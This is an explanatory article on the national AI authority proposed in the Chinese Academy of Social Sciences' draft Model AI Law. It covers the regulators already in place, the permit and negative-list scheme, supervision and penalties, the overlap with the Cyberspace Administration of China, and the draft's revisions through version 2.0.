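# The national AI regulator proposed in China's Model AI Law

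## Who regulated AI in China before the proposal, up to August 2023

The Model AI Law (人工智能示范法) is a draft AI law for China. Scholars led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy, published the first version in August 2023 and had reached version 3.0 by June 2025. They propose a single national AI authority to license, supervise and punish companies that develop AI or offer it to others. Several ministries and agencies now share this work. The draft has no official standing, and as far as is publicly known, the Chinese government had not released its own draft AI law by December 2026.

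In mid-2023 China had no general AI law and no AI regulator, though it had a fair amount of AI regulation. Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, sort Chinese law into four tiers. At the top stand laws from the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature. Below them come administrative regulations from the State Council, which is China's cabinet, then the rules of single departments and of local governments, and last a mass of lesser "normative" documents. They found no comprehensive AI law in the top tier and no regulation specifically about AI in the second. The national rules written for AI sat in the third tier. (The names of at least four of the five authors also appear among the thirty on Zhou, Cao and colleagues' *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, so this is partly an insiders' account, but the ranking itself is not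 in dispute.)

### The agencies and their shares

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and data regulator, had the largest role in regulating AI. It had led three sets of rules, covering recommendation algorithms (which choose what a user sees in a feed), "deep synthesis" (the Chinese legal term that includes deepfakes) and generative AI. All three share an algorithm registry. According to Wang and colleagues, providers of certain services covered by these rules must register detailed information with the CAC before offering those services in China, and the public can read much of it. By August 2024 the registry had about 2,580 entries.

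Other bodies came to AI through powers they already had over something else:

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises part of the handling of personal data and works on technical standards. It headed the group of agencies behind the 2024 guidelines for a national system of AI standards.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology had charge of ethics reviews of science and technology, which reach AI research as well as finished products.
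- The Ministry of Public Security polices the security of networks. Its Multi-Level Protection Scheme, in force since December 2019, extends to cloud services, apps and big data as well as ordinary IT networks, as Barbara Li, a lawyer, explained in PCPD's *A conversation with Ms Barbara Li from Norton Rose Fulbright*, an interview for Hong Kong's privacy commissioner.
- The State Administration for Market Regulation deals with competition and has a share in privacy supervision.
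- Sector regulators set conditions for AI in their own industries. Finance and self-driving cars are the two cases that Wang and colleagues follow in detail.

None of these bodies had AI as its main business.

### The generative AI measures

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which cover chatbots and image generators, show how the agencies divided regulation in practice. They took effect on 15 August 2023. The CAC had released a draft for comment in April, as the Library of Congress noted in *China* (2023), and a CAC meeting adopted the final text on 23 May. The order of 10 July, printed with the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), carries the names of the heads of seven agencies: the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the economic planning agency), the ministries of education, of science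 and technology, of industry and information technology, and of public security, and the broadcasting regulator. According to the order, the CAC adopted the measures and the other six agencies consented, which gives some idea of their relative weight.

The market regulator did not sign, although Article 4 forbids providers to use advantages in algorithms, data or platforms for monopoly or unfair competition.

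The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in English in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, apply only to companies that offer services such as chatbots to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a laboratory that trains a model or a firm that uses one in-house, as long as the public has no access. A company they cover must train on data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using any personal information in the training data. It must also sign agreements with its registered users and label generated images and video. If it finds illegal content, it must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar means, and report the matter to the authorities.

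Article 17 places two further duties on providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" (roughly, those that could sway opinion or bring people together for action). These providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms. The article sets no criteria for passing the assessment and no deadline for the agency that handles it, so providers have to look to other state rules for both. Legally, a filing is a registration rather than a permit. Article 23 requires a permit only where another law or regulation already demands one for the service.

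The number of agencies starts to matter after a service launches. Article 16 assigns supervision to the departments for internet information, economic planning, education, science, industry, public security, broadcasting, and press and publication, each "based on their respective duties". The press regulator was the only one of the eight that had not signed. Any of the competent departments may inspect a provider, which must then explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works. No article names a lead supervisor for domestic services or allows one department's inspection to count for another's.

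The departments penalize violations under the existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. Where those laws set no penalty, the measures don't add fines, but they let the departments issue warnings, criticize publicly and order corrections. The departments can also suspend the service if the case is serious or the provider refuses to make corrections.

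### The 2023 plan and the road to a law

A statute from the top tier could change all this, and in June 2023 the State Council included one in its legislative plan for the year. Caixin Global's *China puts drafting AI law on national legislative agenda* (2023) reported that the plan included preparing an AI bill for review by the NPC Standing Committee, the permanent body that passes most laws between the legislature's annual sessions. Some of the press took this to mean that a bill was close. Feng (2023), for example, wrote in the *South China Morning Post* that lawmakers could expect a draft within the year.

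The official list of projects supports a more modest reading of the cabinet's plans for an AI law. *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023) lists seventeen bills that the cabinet intended to submit and names the bodies responsible for drafting each one, such as the NDRC and the grain reserves administration for the food security bill. It names no drafter for the AI law, which appears separately among thirty-four bills that the cabinet was "preparing" to submit (预备提请). The government's English notice of the plan (State Council, 2023) gives the figure of seventeen draft laws and doesn't mention AI.

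From such a list to a law in force there are several steps, which the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) lays down:

1. A ministry or the State Council's legislative affairs department writes the draft, and the State Council submits it as a bill. An explanation has to go with it, covering among other things how the drafters dealt with major disagreements.
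2. The Council of Chairpersons, the leadership of the Standing Committee, decides whether to put the bill on the agenda. It may first send the bill to a specialist committee, or advise the State Council to improve it.
3. The Standing Committee normally deliberates on the bill at three separate meetings. Between them, the legislature's Constitution and Law Committee gathers the comments and revises the text.
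4. After a meeting the legislature publishes the draft for at least thirty days of public comment, unless the chairpersons decide otherwise.
5. A majority of all Standing Committee members passes the bill, and the president signs the order that promulgates it.

A bill needs only two meetings if agreement is broad, and one in an emergency or if the bill is narrow. Contested bills can take much longer. The Standing Committee considered the property law seven times before sending it to the full congress (Wan, 2026, *How do National People's Congress and its Standing Committee work in legislation*). If disagreement over whether a law is needed or workable delays a bill for two years, the chairpersons may end its deliberation.

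Few bills need more than three readings. NPC Observer's *Term Review* (2023) counts only four of 110 in the legislature of 2018 to 2023, and four of 72 in the one before. A bill that reaches the Standing Committee therefore usually advances. For an AI law, the slow step was likely to be the first, when ministries have to agree on who will hold which powers.

### What a scholars' draft can do

Scholars can take part in that first step under Article 57 of the same law, which lets the bodies in charge invite experts to help with a technical subject or entrust the whole draft to a research institution. Scholars may also write a draft unasked. Only certain state bodies and groups of legislators may submit either kind of draft as a bill. A group submitting a bill to the Standing Committee must include at least ten of the committee's members, while a group submitting one to the full congress must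 be a delegation or at least thirty deputies. A scholars' draft has influence if an official drafter uses it.

The CASS draft seems to have been unsolicited. Zhou Hui is deputy director of the office for cyber and information law at the academy's Institute of Law. The title page of DigiChina's English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), credits a research group that was studying AI ethics review and regulation in China under one of CASS's own major research projects, and mentions no government commission. The group released the draft on 16 August 2023, the day after the generative AI measures took effect. Webster and Zhou reported that month in *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the draft, that the drafters had offered it in their explanation as a reference for legislative work and said a version 2.0 would follow.

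The drafting group later grew. According to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024), Version 2.0 came from experts at twenty academies and universities and one company. Some of them advised the government on AI legislation, which gave the drafters a way to be heard but fell well short of a mandate.

An earlier CASS draft on protecting personal information is the best test of how much a hearing matters. The State Council's Informatization Office commissioned a CASS team to work on the subject in 2003. Zhou Hanhua, a senior CASS legal scholar (not Zhou Hui), recalled in DigiChina's *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History* that the team studied other countries' laws, finished its draft in 2005 and published the research in three volumes the next year. According to Hunton's *Privacy law for China*, the draft applied to public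 bodies as well as companies and would have made them register before they collected or processed personal data.

The effort then stalled for years. When officials returned to the subject in the late 2010s, technology and law had changed so much that the old text was no longer suitable, and Webster and Zhou found little of it in the Personal Information Protection Law that took effect in 2021. By then, Zhang and Ge (2019) had offered their own text, *Personal Information Protection Law (Expert Suggestion Draft)*, also as a reference for legislators.

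The precedent is discouraging for the Model AI Law, particularly because the 2005 team had a government office behind it from the start. Zhou Hanhua had also argued for a new personal data agency, the nearest thing in that debate to a national AI authority, but the 2021 law gave the coordinating role to the CAC. Still, this is a single case, and the text failed mostly because of delay. Webster and Zhou note that scholars' drafts sometimes feed directly into official ones. An AI law that came quickly might borrow a good deal from an existing draft.

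### "Nine dragons governing water"

The drafters wanted a single authority because they feared overlap. A Chinese expression, "nine dragons governing water" (九龙治水), describes government agencies that claim authority over the same matter. Mingli Shi, a contributor to the 2023 forum, read the proposal for a National AI Office as an attempt to prevent such overlap in AI regulation.

Zhou Hui also used the expression in *人工智能法* (杨, 张 and colleagues, 2024), a journal roundtable on whether China needed an AI law. Zhou wrote that version 2.0 set out the duties of one competent authority in order to avoid duplicate regulation by many agencies. Zhou also complained that the existing AI rules ranked low in the legal hierarchy, which limited what they could cover and what regulators could do with them. The generative AI measures, for example, set no fines of their own.

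Han Xuzhi, a law professor in Shanghai who also contributed to the roundtable, pointed out that the CAC's remit had limited its rules to AI *services*. The rules therefore didn't cover products such as self-driving cars and surgical robots, so the division of powers left gaps as well as overlaps. Another contributor, Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, reported that companies often struggled to tell how the evaluation of large models related to science and technology ethics review, and that the two partly repeated each other. Cheng wanted the law to adopt a single assessment system and specify which bodies were in charge.

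This testimony comes from people close to the industry and is plausible, but Cheng gave no figures for how many firms went through the same review twice or what it cost them. It also dates from 2024. When version 1.0 came out, the generative AI measures had been in force for one day, and it was too early to know how badly the seven agencies would interfere with each other's work. The drafters based their argument largely on cybersecurity and data protection, where agencies had already fought over jurisdiction.

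## The National AI Office in version 1.0: permits, supervision and penalties

To deal with overlapping regulators, the drafters put a National AI Office in charge of AI "development and management" in one sentence of Article 12. Everywhere else they call it the national AI authority (国家人工智能主管机关), with powers to write rules, license products, investigate companies and fine them. DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) prints the English and Chinese texts together, which is useful because they differ in a few important places. Neither text specifies the authority's rank, its budget or who appoints its head.

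"Development and management" can conflict. An agency responsible for an industry's growth has a reason to approve doubtful products. An agency that only regulates has a reason to reject sound ones, because it is blamed for accidents and gets little credit for the products it allows.

Article 51, however, gives the national AI authority only regulatory duties. Chapter 2, on promoting AI, covers computing power, public data, training specialists and investment funds, but it assigns these tasks to "the State", to provincial governments or to nobody in particular, and never mentions the authority. The authority would therefore have no obvious subsidies or computing power to give the companies it regulates, which removes the crudest conflict of interest. Its concern for development could still affect how many products it restricted and how readily it forgave violations.

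### The negative list and the conditions for a permit

Under Article 23, AI products and services on a "negative list" need a permit, while the rest need only a filing. The authority updates the list periodically and "takes the lead" (牵头) in writing it, which presumably means other agencies would contribute, though the article doesn't name any.

In choosing what to list, the authority must weigh the AI's importance to economic and social development. It must also weigh the harm to national security, the public interest, private rights or economic order if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed, illegally obtained or illegally used the AI. The draft has no list of banned applications, as the lawyer Hunter Dorwart noted in the same forum as Webster and Zhou.

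Under Article 24, a company needs the permit before it starts research and development or offers the product to anyone. The generative AI measures are much narrower, covering only services to the public. Article 71 counts designing algorithms, labelling data and training models as research and development, so a university group would need a permit to train a listed model even if it never meant to release it. The draft makes no exception for pure science. It also does not treat open-source models differently, which Qiheng Chen, another contributor to the forum, criticized.

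To get a permit, an applicant must meet the conditions in Article 25:

- It is a legal person established in China, and the main person in charge is a Chinese citizen.
- It employs full-time specialists in quality, safety, human supervision and compliance. (The Chinese text adds that they must be suited to the risk, which the translation leaves out.)
- It has systems for quality management, data security and ethics review.
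- It has technical safeguards that keep the AI safe and controllable, and an emergency procedure suited to the risk.
- It has suitable premises, facilities and funding.

Other laws and regulations may add to these requirements. The article sets no cap on foreign ownership, so a foreign company's Chinese subsidiary could qualify if a Chinese citizen ran it. An individual programmer could not qualify, and neither could a foreign company with only a local representative, an arrangement Article 41 otherwise accepts.

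Concordia AI, the Beijing organization that led the translation, interpreted the conditions on human supervision and controllability as reflecting a worry about losing control of advanced AI. Its *AI Safety in China #1* also cites Article 50, which requires that people be able to intervene in a listed service or take it over at any time while it runs. That reading is plausible, but neither the conditions nor Article 50 sets a test that a system has to pass.

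### One application, day by day

Suppose an invented company, Lanting Robotics, wants to develop software for a surgical robot, and the negative list includes such software. Under Article 26, it submits proof of its legal status, premises, funding and the nationality of the person in charge. It also submits its specialists' qualifications, its internal rules and evidence of how they work in practice, a catalogue of technical documents, a summary of logs from its safeguards and a safety assessment report.

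Some of this would be hard to supply. Lanting cannot begin development without the permit, so it has no system to assess and probably little to log. The drafters seem to have written the article with finished products in mind.

If the authority accepts the application on Tuesday 1 July, Article 27 sets these deadlines:

1. By 15 July, ten working days later, the authority finishes a preliminary review of whether the papers meet the requirements.
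2. By 15 August, 45 days after acceptance, it grants or refuses the permit. If it refuses, it must give Lanting its reasons in writing.
3. If it can't decide in time, the head of the authority may approve ten more days, to 25 August, and the authority must explain the delay to Lanting.

The longest possible wait is therefore 55 days from acceptance, because the ten working days fall within the 45. The Chinese text counts both periods from acceptance (受理), the formal step by which an agency takes on a case. The English translation is slightly less clear because it starts the preliminary review when the authority receives the application.

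These limits are not entirely firm. No article limits how long the authority may take to accept the papers for review once they are handed in. If the papers are incomplete, the authority may ask for more, and the draft leaves open whether the time limit is paused while the authority waits. A missed deadline doesn't count as approval, so if the authority hasn't decided by 26 August, Lanting still has no permit and may not start.

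The permit states its scope and duration, and Lanting may apply to renew it six months before it expires. Article 29 also requires a new application if the company goes beyond that scope, or if technical improvements, new uses or new groups of users change the risk. This could be the system's heaviest burden on companies that update their software every few weeks, because each update might change the risk and no article specifies who decides whether it has.

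Under Article 28, the authority must suspend a permit before revoking it, so a single security incident, however serious, would not be enough for revocation. The authority may suspend the permit and set a deadline for corrections if a company breaks the law and has a major security incident, several smaller ones or repeated penalties. It may revoke the permit only if the company misses the deadline, or has another incident or penalty after the suspension.

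Filing is much less demanding than applying for a permit. A provider outside the negative list launches its product first, then has ten working days to submit its contact details, the product's name and area of use, the type of algorithm and a safety self-assessment (Article 44). If the documents are complete, the authority must register the filing and issue a number within thirty working days (Article 45). This is about six weeks, nearly as long as the 45 days for a permit, but the product is already on sale, and the draft gives no ground for rejecting a complete filing. Version 1.0 requires every provider outside the list to file, which could cover a very large number of companies, but version 2.0 narrowed this duty.

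### A list with nothing on it

Version 1.0 names no products for the negative list, even as examples. Mingli Shi objected in the forum that the draft lacked details or criteria, and that a long or vague list could hold back AI, which the drafters hoped to avoid. Jason Zhou, of Concordia AI, agreed that the balance between innovation and safety would depend on the list's exact contents. Zhou added that the draft did not explain how the authority would draw up the list or how the list related to the science ministry's ethics reviews.

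Shi slightly overstates this, because Article 23 does contain criteria, but they hardly narrow the choice. Almost any widely used AI meets the criterion of importance to the economy. The test of harm is also odd, because it measures the damage from an attack on the AI or from its illegal use. It does not clearly cover hiring software that discriminates while working as designed, or an autonomous system that fails on its own.

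Article 43 gives special duties to developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. For example, they must set up an independent body, made up mostly of outsiders, to supervise development. But the draft leaves open whether they need a permit, which was probably what a Chinese AI company most wanted to know in August 2023.

Article 73 gives companies some protection by requiring the authority to publish the list at least six months before the law takes effect. The authority would therefore have to start work before the law that creates it was in force. It would only have to publish later changes promptly, so a company whose existing product was added in an update would have no guaranteed time to apply for a permit. The draft also does not require the authority to consult anyone outside government before updating the list.

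In the roundtable by 杨 and colleagues, Zhou Hui, one of the drafters, explained that they preferred a list because AI changes quickly and risk grades with unclear standards would upset companies' expectations and raise their compliance costs. With a list, the state checks the listed activities beforehand and supervises the others afterwards. Wang and colleagues say the aim is to concentrate oversight where it is most needed. According to Johanna Costigan's contribution to the forum, Wang Jun, another drafter, argued that clear obligations improve the business environment.

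This is a good argument for a company that has a finished and precise list. But under Article 23 the authority would still do a kind of grading, by importance and potential harm, in place of each company. Companies would gain certainty if the authority wrote clear entries, but until then they would depend heavily on its judgement.

Letting a regulator decide what goes on the negative list is defensible, since a list fixed in statute would soon be out of date. The drafters could still have required public consultation, regular review dates and a grace period for newly listed products. They kept the basic approach in later versions. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) still bases licensing on a negative list, and Zhou and colleagues call the licensing in version 3.0 "risk-calibrated". The rival Scholars' Draft did not require such permits, according to Concordia AI's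 *AI Safety in China #13*.

### Supervision

Article 51 makes the authority responsible for writing rules and guidance, organizing standards, and arranging the monitoring, evaluation and auditing of AI technology. It must also set up a risk warning system and an emergency procedure for safety incidents, handle complaints and investigate violations. Article 34 requires providers to report security incidents to the authority, including what happened, how far the effects spread and what they did about it. Article 70 lets the authority order other state bodies to correct a failure to carry out their duties under the law.

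Shi argued that a new agency would need concrete powers of investigation, regulation and enforcement. Version 1.0 sets out penalties in some detail but covers investigation in one line of Article 51. No article lets officials enter a company's premises, copy its records or test its models. A later regulation could fill this gap, since Article 57 requires the authority to establish its own enforcement procedures in accordance with the law.

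The nearest thing to an inspection power is the summons (约谈) in Article 54. If the national authority or a local one finds a significant risk or a safety incident, it may call the company in and require it to:

- remove the danger;
- explain how it develops and runs the AI, and how the AI affects the people concerned;
- hire a professional body to audit its compliance.

A company that promises to fix the problem by a deadline, and can effectively prevent harm, may continue its work. But the national authority can order a halt if it believes the work may cause harm. This is a low threshold, and the article sets no time limit on the halt, so in an emergency this power would probably matter more than the slow procedure for revoking permits.

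Article 56 also lets the authority relax the rules through a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out products under supervision with lighter obligations. The authority would decide who may join, how the trials run, and how far to reduce participants' duties and liability. The article sets no limits on these decisions, so the authority could apparently admit products on the negative list and excuse their makers from much of the law.

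Article 59 covers foreign companies and individuals. If their AI activities violate the rights of Chinese citizens, or harm national security or the public interest, the authority may put them on a public register and restrict or ban their AI activities in China. The Model AI Law confusingly uses the term "negative list" (负面清单) for both this register and the list in Article 23, where a listed product such as a surgical robot can still get a permit.

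### Penalties and how to avoid them

Version 1.0 lets the national AI authority impose fines as well as orders and warnings:

| Violation | Penalties for the company | Fines for the people responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a duty in Articles 34 to 51 (Article 61) | Correction order, warning, loss of illegal gains, suspension or end of the service; up to 1 million yuan if it refuses to correct | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
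| Serious breach of the same duties (Article 61) | Loss of illegal gains; up to 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue; possible suspension of business or loss of licences | 100,000 to 1 million yuan |
| Work on listed AI without a permit or beyond its scope (Article 63) | Order to stop; up to 4% of the previous year's revenue | None stated |
| Filing obtained by deception (Article 64) | Cancellation, warning and public criticism; 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if serious | None stated |

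If Lanting had revenue of 2 billion yuan last year, 4% would be 80 million yuan. If it had revenue of 500 million, 4% would be 20 million, but for a serious breach under Article 61 the authority could apparently apply the fixed ceiling of 50 million instead. The two ceilings are equal at revenue of 1.25 billion yuan. The draft doesn't specify whether revenue means sales in China or worldwide, which could change the maximum fine for a multinational many times over.

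Article 63 caps the fine for training a listed model without a permit at 4% of the previous year's revenue, with no fixed sum as an alternative. A start-up that had no revenue that year would have to stop, but could not be fined under it. The same start-up could be fined up to 50 million yuan under Article 61 for a serious failure to label synthetic images. The penalties for filing are just as uneven. A provider that refuses an order to file risks a fine of up to 1 million yuan, while one that files false papers risks at most 100,000 yuan under Article 64.

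Several cross-references are also wrong in the Chinese original, so they are not translation errors. Article 63 punishes violations of Article 32, which only lets people ask the authority for explanations, rather than Article 24, which contains the duty to obtain a permit. Article 61 covers breaches of Articles 34 to 51, although the duties of developers and providers are in Articles 33 to 50. Read literally, it leaves out the duty to test AI for safety before release (Article 33) and includes the authority's own duties (Article 51). A second paragraph of Article 64, missing from the English translation, cites Article 42 for a duty to cancel filings that is in Article 49.

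The drafters probably renumbered the articles late and did not update some cross-references. These errors matter little in a scholars' proposal, but in a statute they would give an unlicensed developer a decent argument against the fine.

The authority has wide discretion over whether to punish. Under Article 62, it weighs intent, damage, remedies, past violations and whether the company reported the problem. Article 55 requires it to draw up a list of minor violations that it will handle through criticism, education and meetings instead of penalties.

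Article 69 goes furthest, requiring the authority to treat a violation as minor and waive the penalty if an evaluation finds the company's compliance system effective. In criminal cases, prosecutors may consider such an evaluation when deciding whether to arrest or charge. The article doesn't exclude serious administrative violations from the waiver or specify who conducts the evaluation. If the authority, which is also responsible for developing China's AI industry, did the evaluation itself, it could spare a favoured company almost any fine.

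## Sharing power with the CAC and the ministries, and the revisions of 2023 to 2025

Version 1.0 gives the national AI authority a long list of powers without taking any from the agencies that already regulate AI. The main rule on how they would work together is the rest of Article 12, which in DigiChina's translation requires other government departments and "military-related departments" to cooperate closely, strengthen coordination and do their own part of the work "based on their respective responsibilities". The generative AI measures use almost the same words to divide supervision among eight departments, so the drafters' plan to end the overlap among regulators (the "nine dragons") partly relies on the formula they criticized.

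Version 1.0 has no exemption for military AI, so read literally, it would require an army laboratory to get a permit from a civilian office before training a listed model. In the 2024 roundtable by 杨 and colleagues, Han Xuzhi thought it impossible for military projects to report directly to civilian departments and wanted separate rules for them.

Article 12 repeats the arrangement at local level. In the provinces and certain large cities, AI departments and "other relevant departments" would manage AI together under national regulations. The article does not specify whether a local AI department answers to the national authority or to the local government. This would matter if a city had invested in a company under investigation. It is also unclear which levels of local government would have AI regulators, because Article 12 goes no lower than the large cities, while Article 54 lets local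 AI regulators "at all levels" summon companies.

Three other articles deal with particular points of contact:

- **Security review (Article 52).** Anyone whose AI work may affect national security must pass a security review under existing national regulations, and the result is final. The article names no reviewer, so the present ones would presumably carry on. Article 53 has the AI authority set time limits for security reviews as well as for permits and filings, but an agency that runs a review under its own regulations might not accept a deadline from outside.
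- **Licences (Article 61).** To have a company's other permits or its business licence revoked after a serious violation, the authority must notify the bodies responsible for them. The article doesn't oblige those bodies to agree.
- **Orders to state bodies (Article 70).** The AI authority shares its power to correct other state bodies with those bodies' superiors, and the officials responsible for a failure face punishment.

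Article 70 looks like the strongest of these because it would let the authority give orders to a ministry, but it covers only duties that the AI law creates. The law gives other departments hardly any duties beyond cooperation, so a ministry that investigated a chatbot under its own rules, in parallel with the AI authority, would arguably not have breached any. An order would also have little effect unless the authority ranked high enough to give it.

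### What would happen to the CAC

The English translation never names the CAC. No article transfers the algorithm registry to the new authority, repeals the generative AI measures or stops the CAC from writing more rules. A chatbot company could therefore register its algorithm with the CAC before launch and file much of the same information with the AI authority afterwards. Article 44 requires the "proposed public content for the algorithm filing", wording that seems to come from the CAC's system.

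The draft also does not require the National AI Office to be a new organization, so the State Council could create one or give the title to an existing agency. The name would suit either choice, since the CAC is also an "office" in Chinese (国家互联网信息办公室). Giving the CAC the title would immediately end some of the overlap, but it would also put surgical robots and factory software under an agency whose main concern is the internet.

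The amount of work at stake is considerable. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a lawyers' guide to the position in 2026, describes a system in which other agencies already perform most of the tasks that version 1.0 assigns to the authority:

| Task of the national AI authority in version 1.0 | Who performed it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Writing AI rules (Article 51) | The CAC led most of the rules specific to AI |
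| Receiving filings (Articles 44 and 45) | The CAC, for algorithms |
| Organizing standards (Article 51) | The Standardization Administration issued national standards; a technical committee wrote those on cybersecurity and data |
| Handling complaints (Article 51) | The CAC, which opened a public reporting platform for AI in June 2026 |
| Investigating violations (Article 51) | The CAC; the police for fraud and deepfake crimes; the market regulator for misleading claims about AI |

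The permit is the one large power that the authority would not have to share with or take from another agency. Sector regulators approve certain products, but no agency in the guide licenses AI development in general. Companies would still face two regulators. Lanting, the invented maker of surgical robots, would need the authority's permit and would also have to satisfy the National Medical Products Administration, which regulates AI in health care. Version 1.0 does not let one agency's assessment count for the other.

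### The objections of August 2023

In Webster and Zhou's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law*, the forum that accompanied the translation, Mingli Shi argued that the law would have to limit the agencies that already had an interest in AI, as well as give the new office concrete powers. Without those limits, the agencies would keep claiming the same responsibilities, and the office might struggle even to get them to cooperate.

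Shi's evidence was the Personal Information Protection Law, under which the CAC coordinates supervision but still shares it with the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police and various sector regulators. The comparison is a fair warning but not an exact one, because the AI authority would issue permits and impose fines as well as coordinate. Those powers would make it harder to ignore, but they wouldn't stop another agency from opening a case about the same conduct.

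Competition is one area where the AI authority's powers would overlap with the market regulator's. Article 43 forbids developers of foundation models to abuse a dominant market position, and Article 61 lets the AI authority punish them if they do, but the market regulator already handles abuse of dominance. Version 1.0 has no rule on which of the two takes a case, whether they must consult each other, or what happens if they disagree about whether a company is dominant.

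Qiheng Chen pointed out that existing agencies already have authority over many of the issues that AI raises, such as competition and privacy, and over the industries that use it. To give an AI regulator a separate jurisdiction, the drafters would first have to establish which harms are new and beyond the reach of existing law.

Chen left that question open, and version 1.0 doesn't answer it. If the test were applied strictly, the regulator would probably be much smaller than the one in the draft. The training of powerful models before their public release would be a good candidate for its oversight, because the generative AI measures don't cover it. A shop's use of an algorithm to overcharge loyal customers would not be, since the market regulator can already deal with unfair pricing.

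There is a case for drawing the line less strictly, because an agency may have the legal power to deal with a harm but lack the engineers to detect it. A single expert body could serve several regulators. This supports sharing expertise but doesn't by itself justify a second set of fines.

Some of the duties in version 1.0 repeat those in data protection law. Hunter Dorwart thought companies could fold many of them into their existing practices, for instance by adding AI to their privacy notices, using one impact assessment for several purposes and keeping one set of records. Duplicate filings and security assessments would be harder to absorb.

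Data protection law and Version 1.0 also divide liability differently. Data protection law distinguishes companies that decide how to use personal data from those that process it for another company, while Version 1.0 divides companies into developers, providers and users of AI. A firm that fine-tunes a model on a bank's customer records could therefore be a processor under data protection law but a developer under Version 1.0. Dorwart expected this mismatch to complicate commercial contracts.

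Automated decisions are another area of overlap. The personal information law already has provisions on them, and Article 36 of version 1.0 would add a right to demand an explanation when an AI product has a large impact on someone's interests. Dorwart knew of no case in which the authorities had enforced the existing provisions. If that was right, the greater risk for a person refused a loan by an algorithm was that each regulator would leave the complaint to the other rather than compete over it.

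Dorwart also wondered how the CAC and China's new national data bureau would divide enforcement, and expected the answer soon.

### Versions 1.1 and 2.0

CASS issued the first revision, version 1.1, on 7 September 2023, about three weeks after the original and too soon to deal with much of this. According to *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), a short notice from the law firm Akin, the revision covered safety and the allocation of responsibilities and legal liability. The notice mentions no change to the national AI authority.

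CASS and the Internet Society of China launched version 2.0 on 16 April 2024 at a conference with several universities. *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (Global Times, 2024) focuses on open source and IP protection and doesn't discuss a new regulator. It reports that companies had registered 117 large models with the CAC by March, so the CAC's registry was already growing while the drafters revised their plans for another.

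Zhou Hui gave a fuller account in the roundtable by 杨 and colleagues, published in May 2024. It describes the draft's chapters but doesn't quote the articles. Zhou Hui also alternates between describing what version 2.0 contains and what an AI law should contain, so the account is a better guide to the drafters' intentions than to their wording.

Zhou Hui wrote that an AI law should keep a designated authority and set out its duties more systematically. Three of the four duties Zhou gives as examples were already in Article 51 of version 1.0. The fourth, reporting on the development and governance of AI, is new. Zhou does not specify who would receive the reports. If they went to the State Council or the legislature, the authority would at least have a regular opportunity to raise complaints about other agencies.

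The account calls the body the national AI authority and never uses the name "National AI Office". It leaves open whether the government would have to create a new organization. Wang and colleagues describe the Model AI Law as recommending "the establishment of a national AI authority to coordinate regulation", which suggests a new body that works through the other regulators instead of replacing them. Coordination is a more modest role than the permits and fines of version 1.0 imply, but a one-line summary can't settle what the clause requires.

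Version 2.0 also has the authority set up an AI ethics expert committee to study ethical questions and guide ethics reviews. But the science ministry was already in charge of those reviews, so the committee would be guiding another body's process. Zhou Hui does not explain whether the committee's advice would bind the ministry or the companies under review, or who would choose its members.

The government has since set up a similar system of ethics review without a national AI authority. The Legal 500 describes trial measures on AI ethics review, in force since March 2026, which the industry ministry issued jointly with other bodies. Most AI projects go before an ethics committee inside the organization that runs them. Some riskier projects, such as highly autonomous systems in safety-critical settings, may also need a review by outside experts. The measures also provide for a national expert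 database and service centres. An ethics committee under a new authority would have to work alongside these existing arrangements.

The closest thing to a reply to Shi on how agencies should divide their work is "collaborative supervision" (协同监管), which Zhou Hui lists, without elaborating, among the mechanisms that the governance chapter could include. The term could cover anything from occasional meetings to joint inspections or a rule that every agency must accept the same safety assessment. Only a shared assessment would spare companies much duplicate work.

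Version 2.0 makes a more definite change to filing. Only providers with a certain number of users would have to file, rather than every provider outside the negative list. Organizations that only do research and development would also be exempt. Zhou Hui gives no figure for the threshold but presents the change as a way to reduce the cost of regulation.

It would reduce the authority's workload too, though it wouldn't remove the overlap with the CAC, because the two systems select companies on different grounds. The generative AI measures require a filing if a service could sway public opinion or mobilize people, however few use it. Consider three invented products:

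- A political chatbot with 2,000 users would file with the CAC and probably not with the AI authority.
- A popular program for planning factory shifts would probably file only with the AI authority.
- A chatbot with 50 million users would file with both, unless the law merged the registries.

The duplication would thus remain for the largest public services, which regulators are most likely to want to inspect.

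Version 2.0 moves power away from the centre in one respect. Zhou Hui describes special AI zones whose host cities would have more freedom to govern AI, provided that the national legal system remained uniform. China has regulated self-driving cars in a similar way. Wang and colleagues trace the first local rules on road tests to Beijing in December 2017. Shanghai issued more detailed rules in February 2018, and three ministries issued national rules that April. In 2022 Shenzhen passed the first local legislation specifically for self-driving cars, which gave driverless cars a clear legal basis on its roads.

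This is an encouraging precedent for local trials, but online models, unlike cars, aren't confined to one area. If two zones set different conditions for the same chatbot, its provider would need to know which city's rules applied to users elsewhere. Wang and colleagues also found that local AI regulations, including Shanghai's, mostly repeated existing provisions and promoted the local industry, so cities may need more than extra autonomy to produce rules worth copying.

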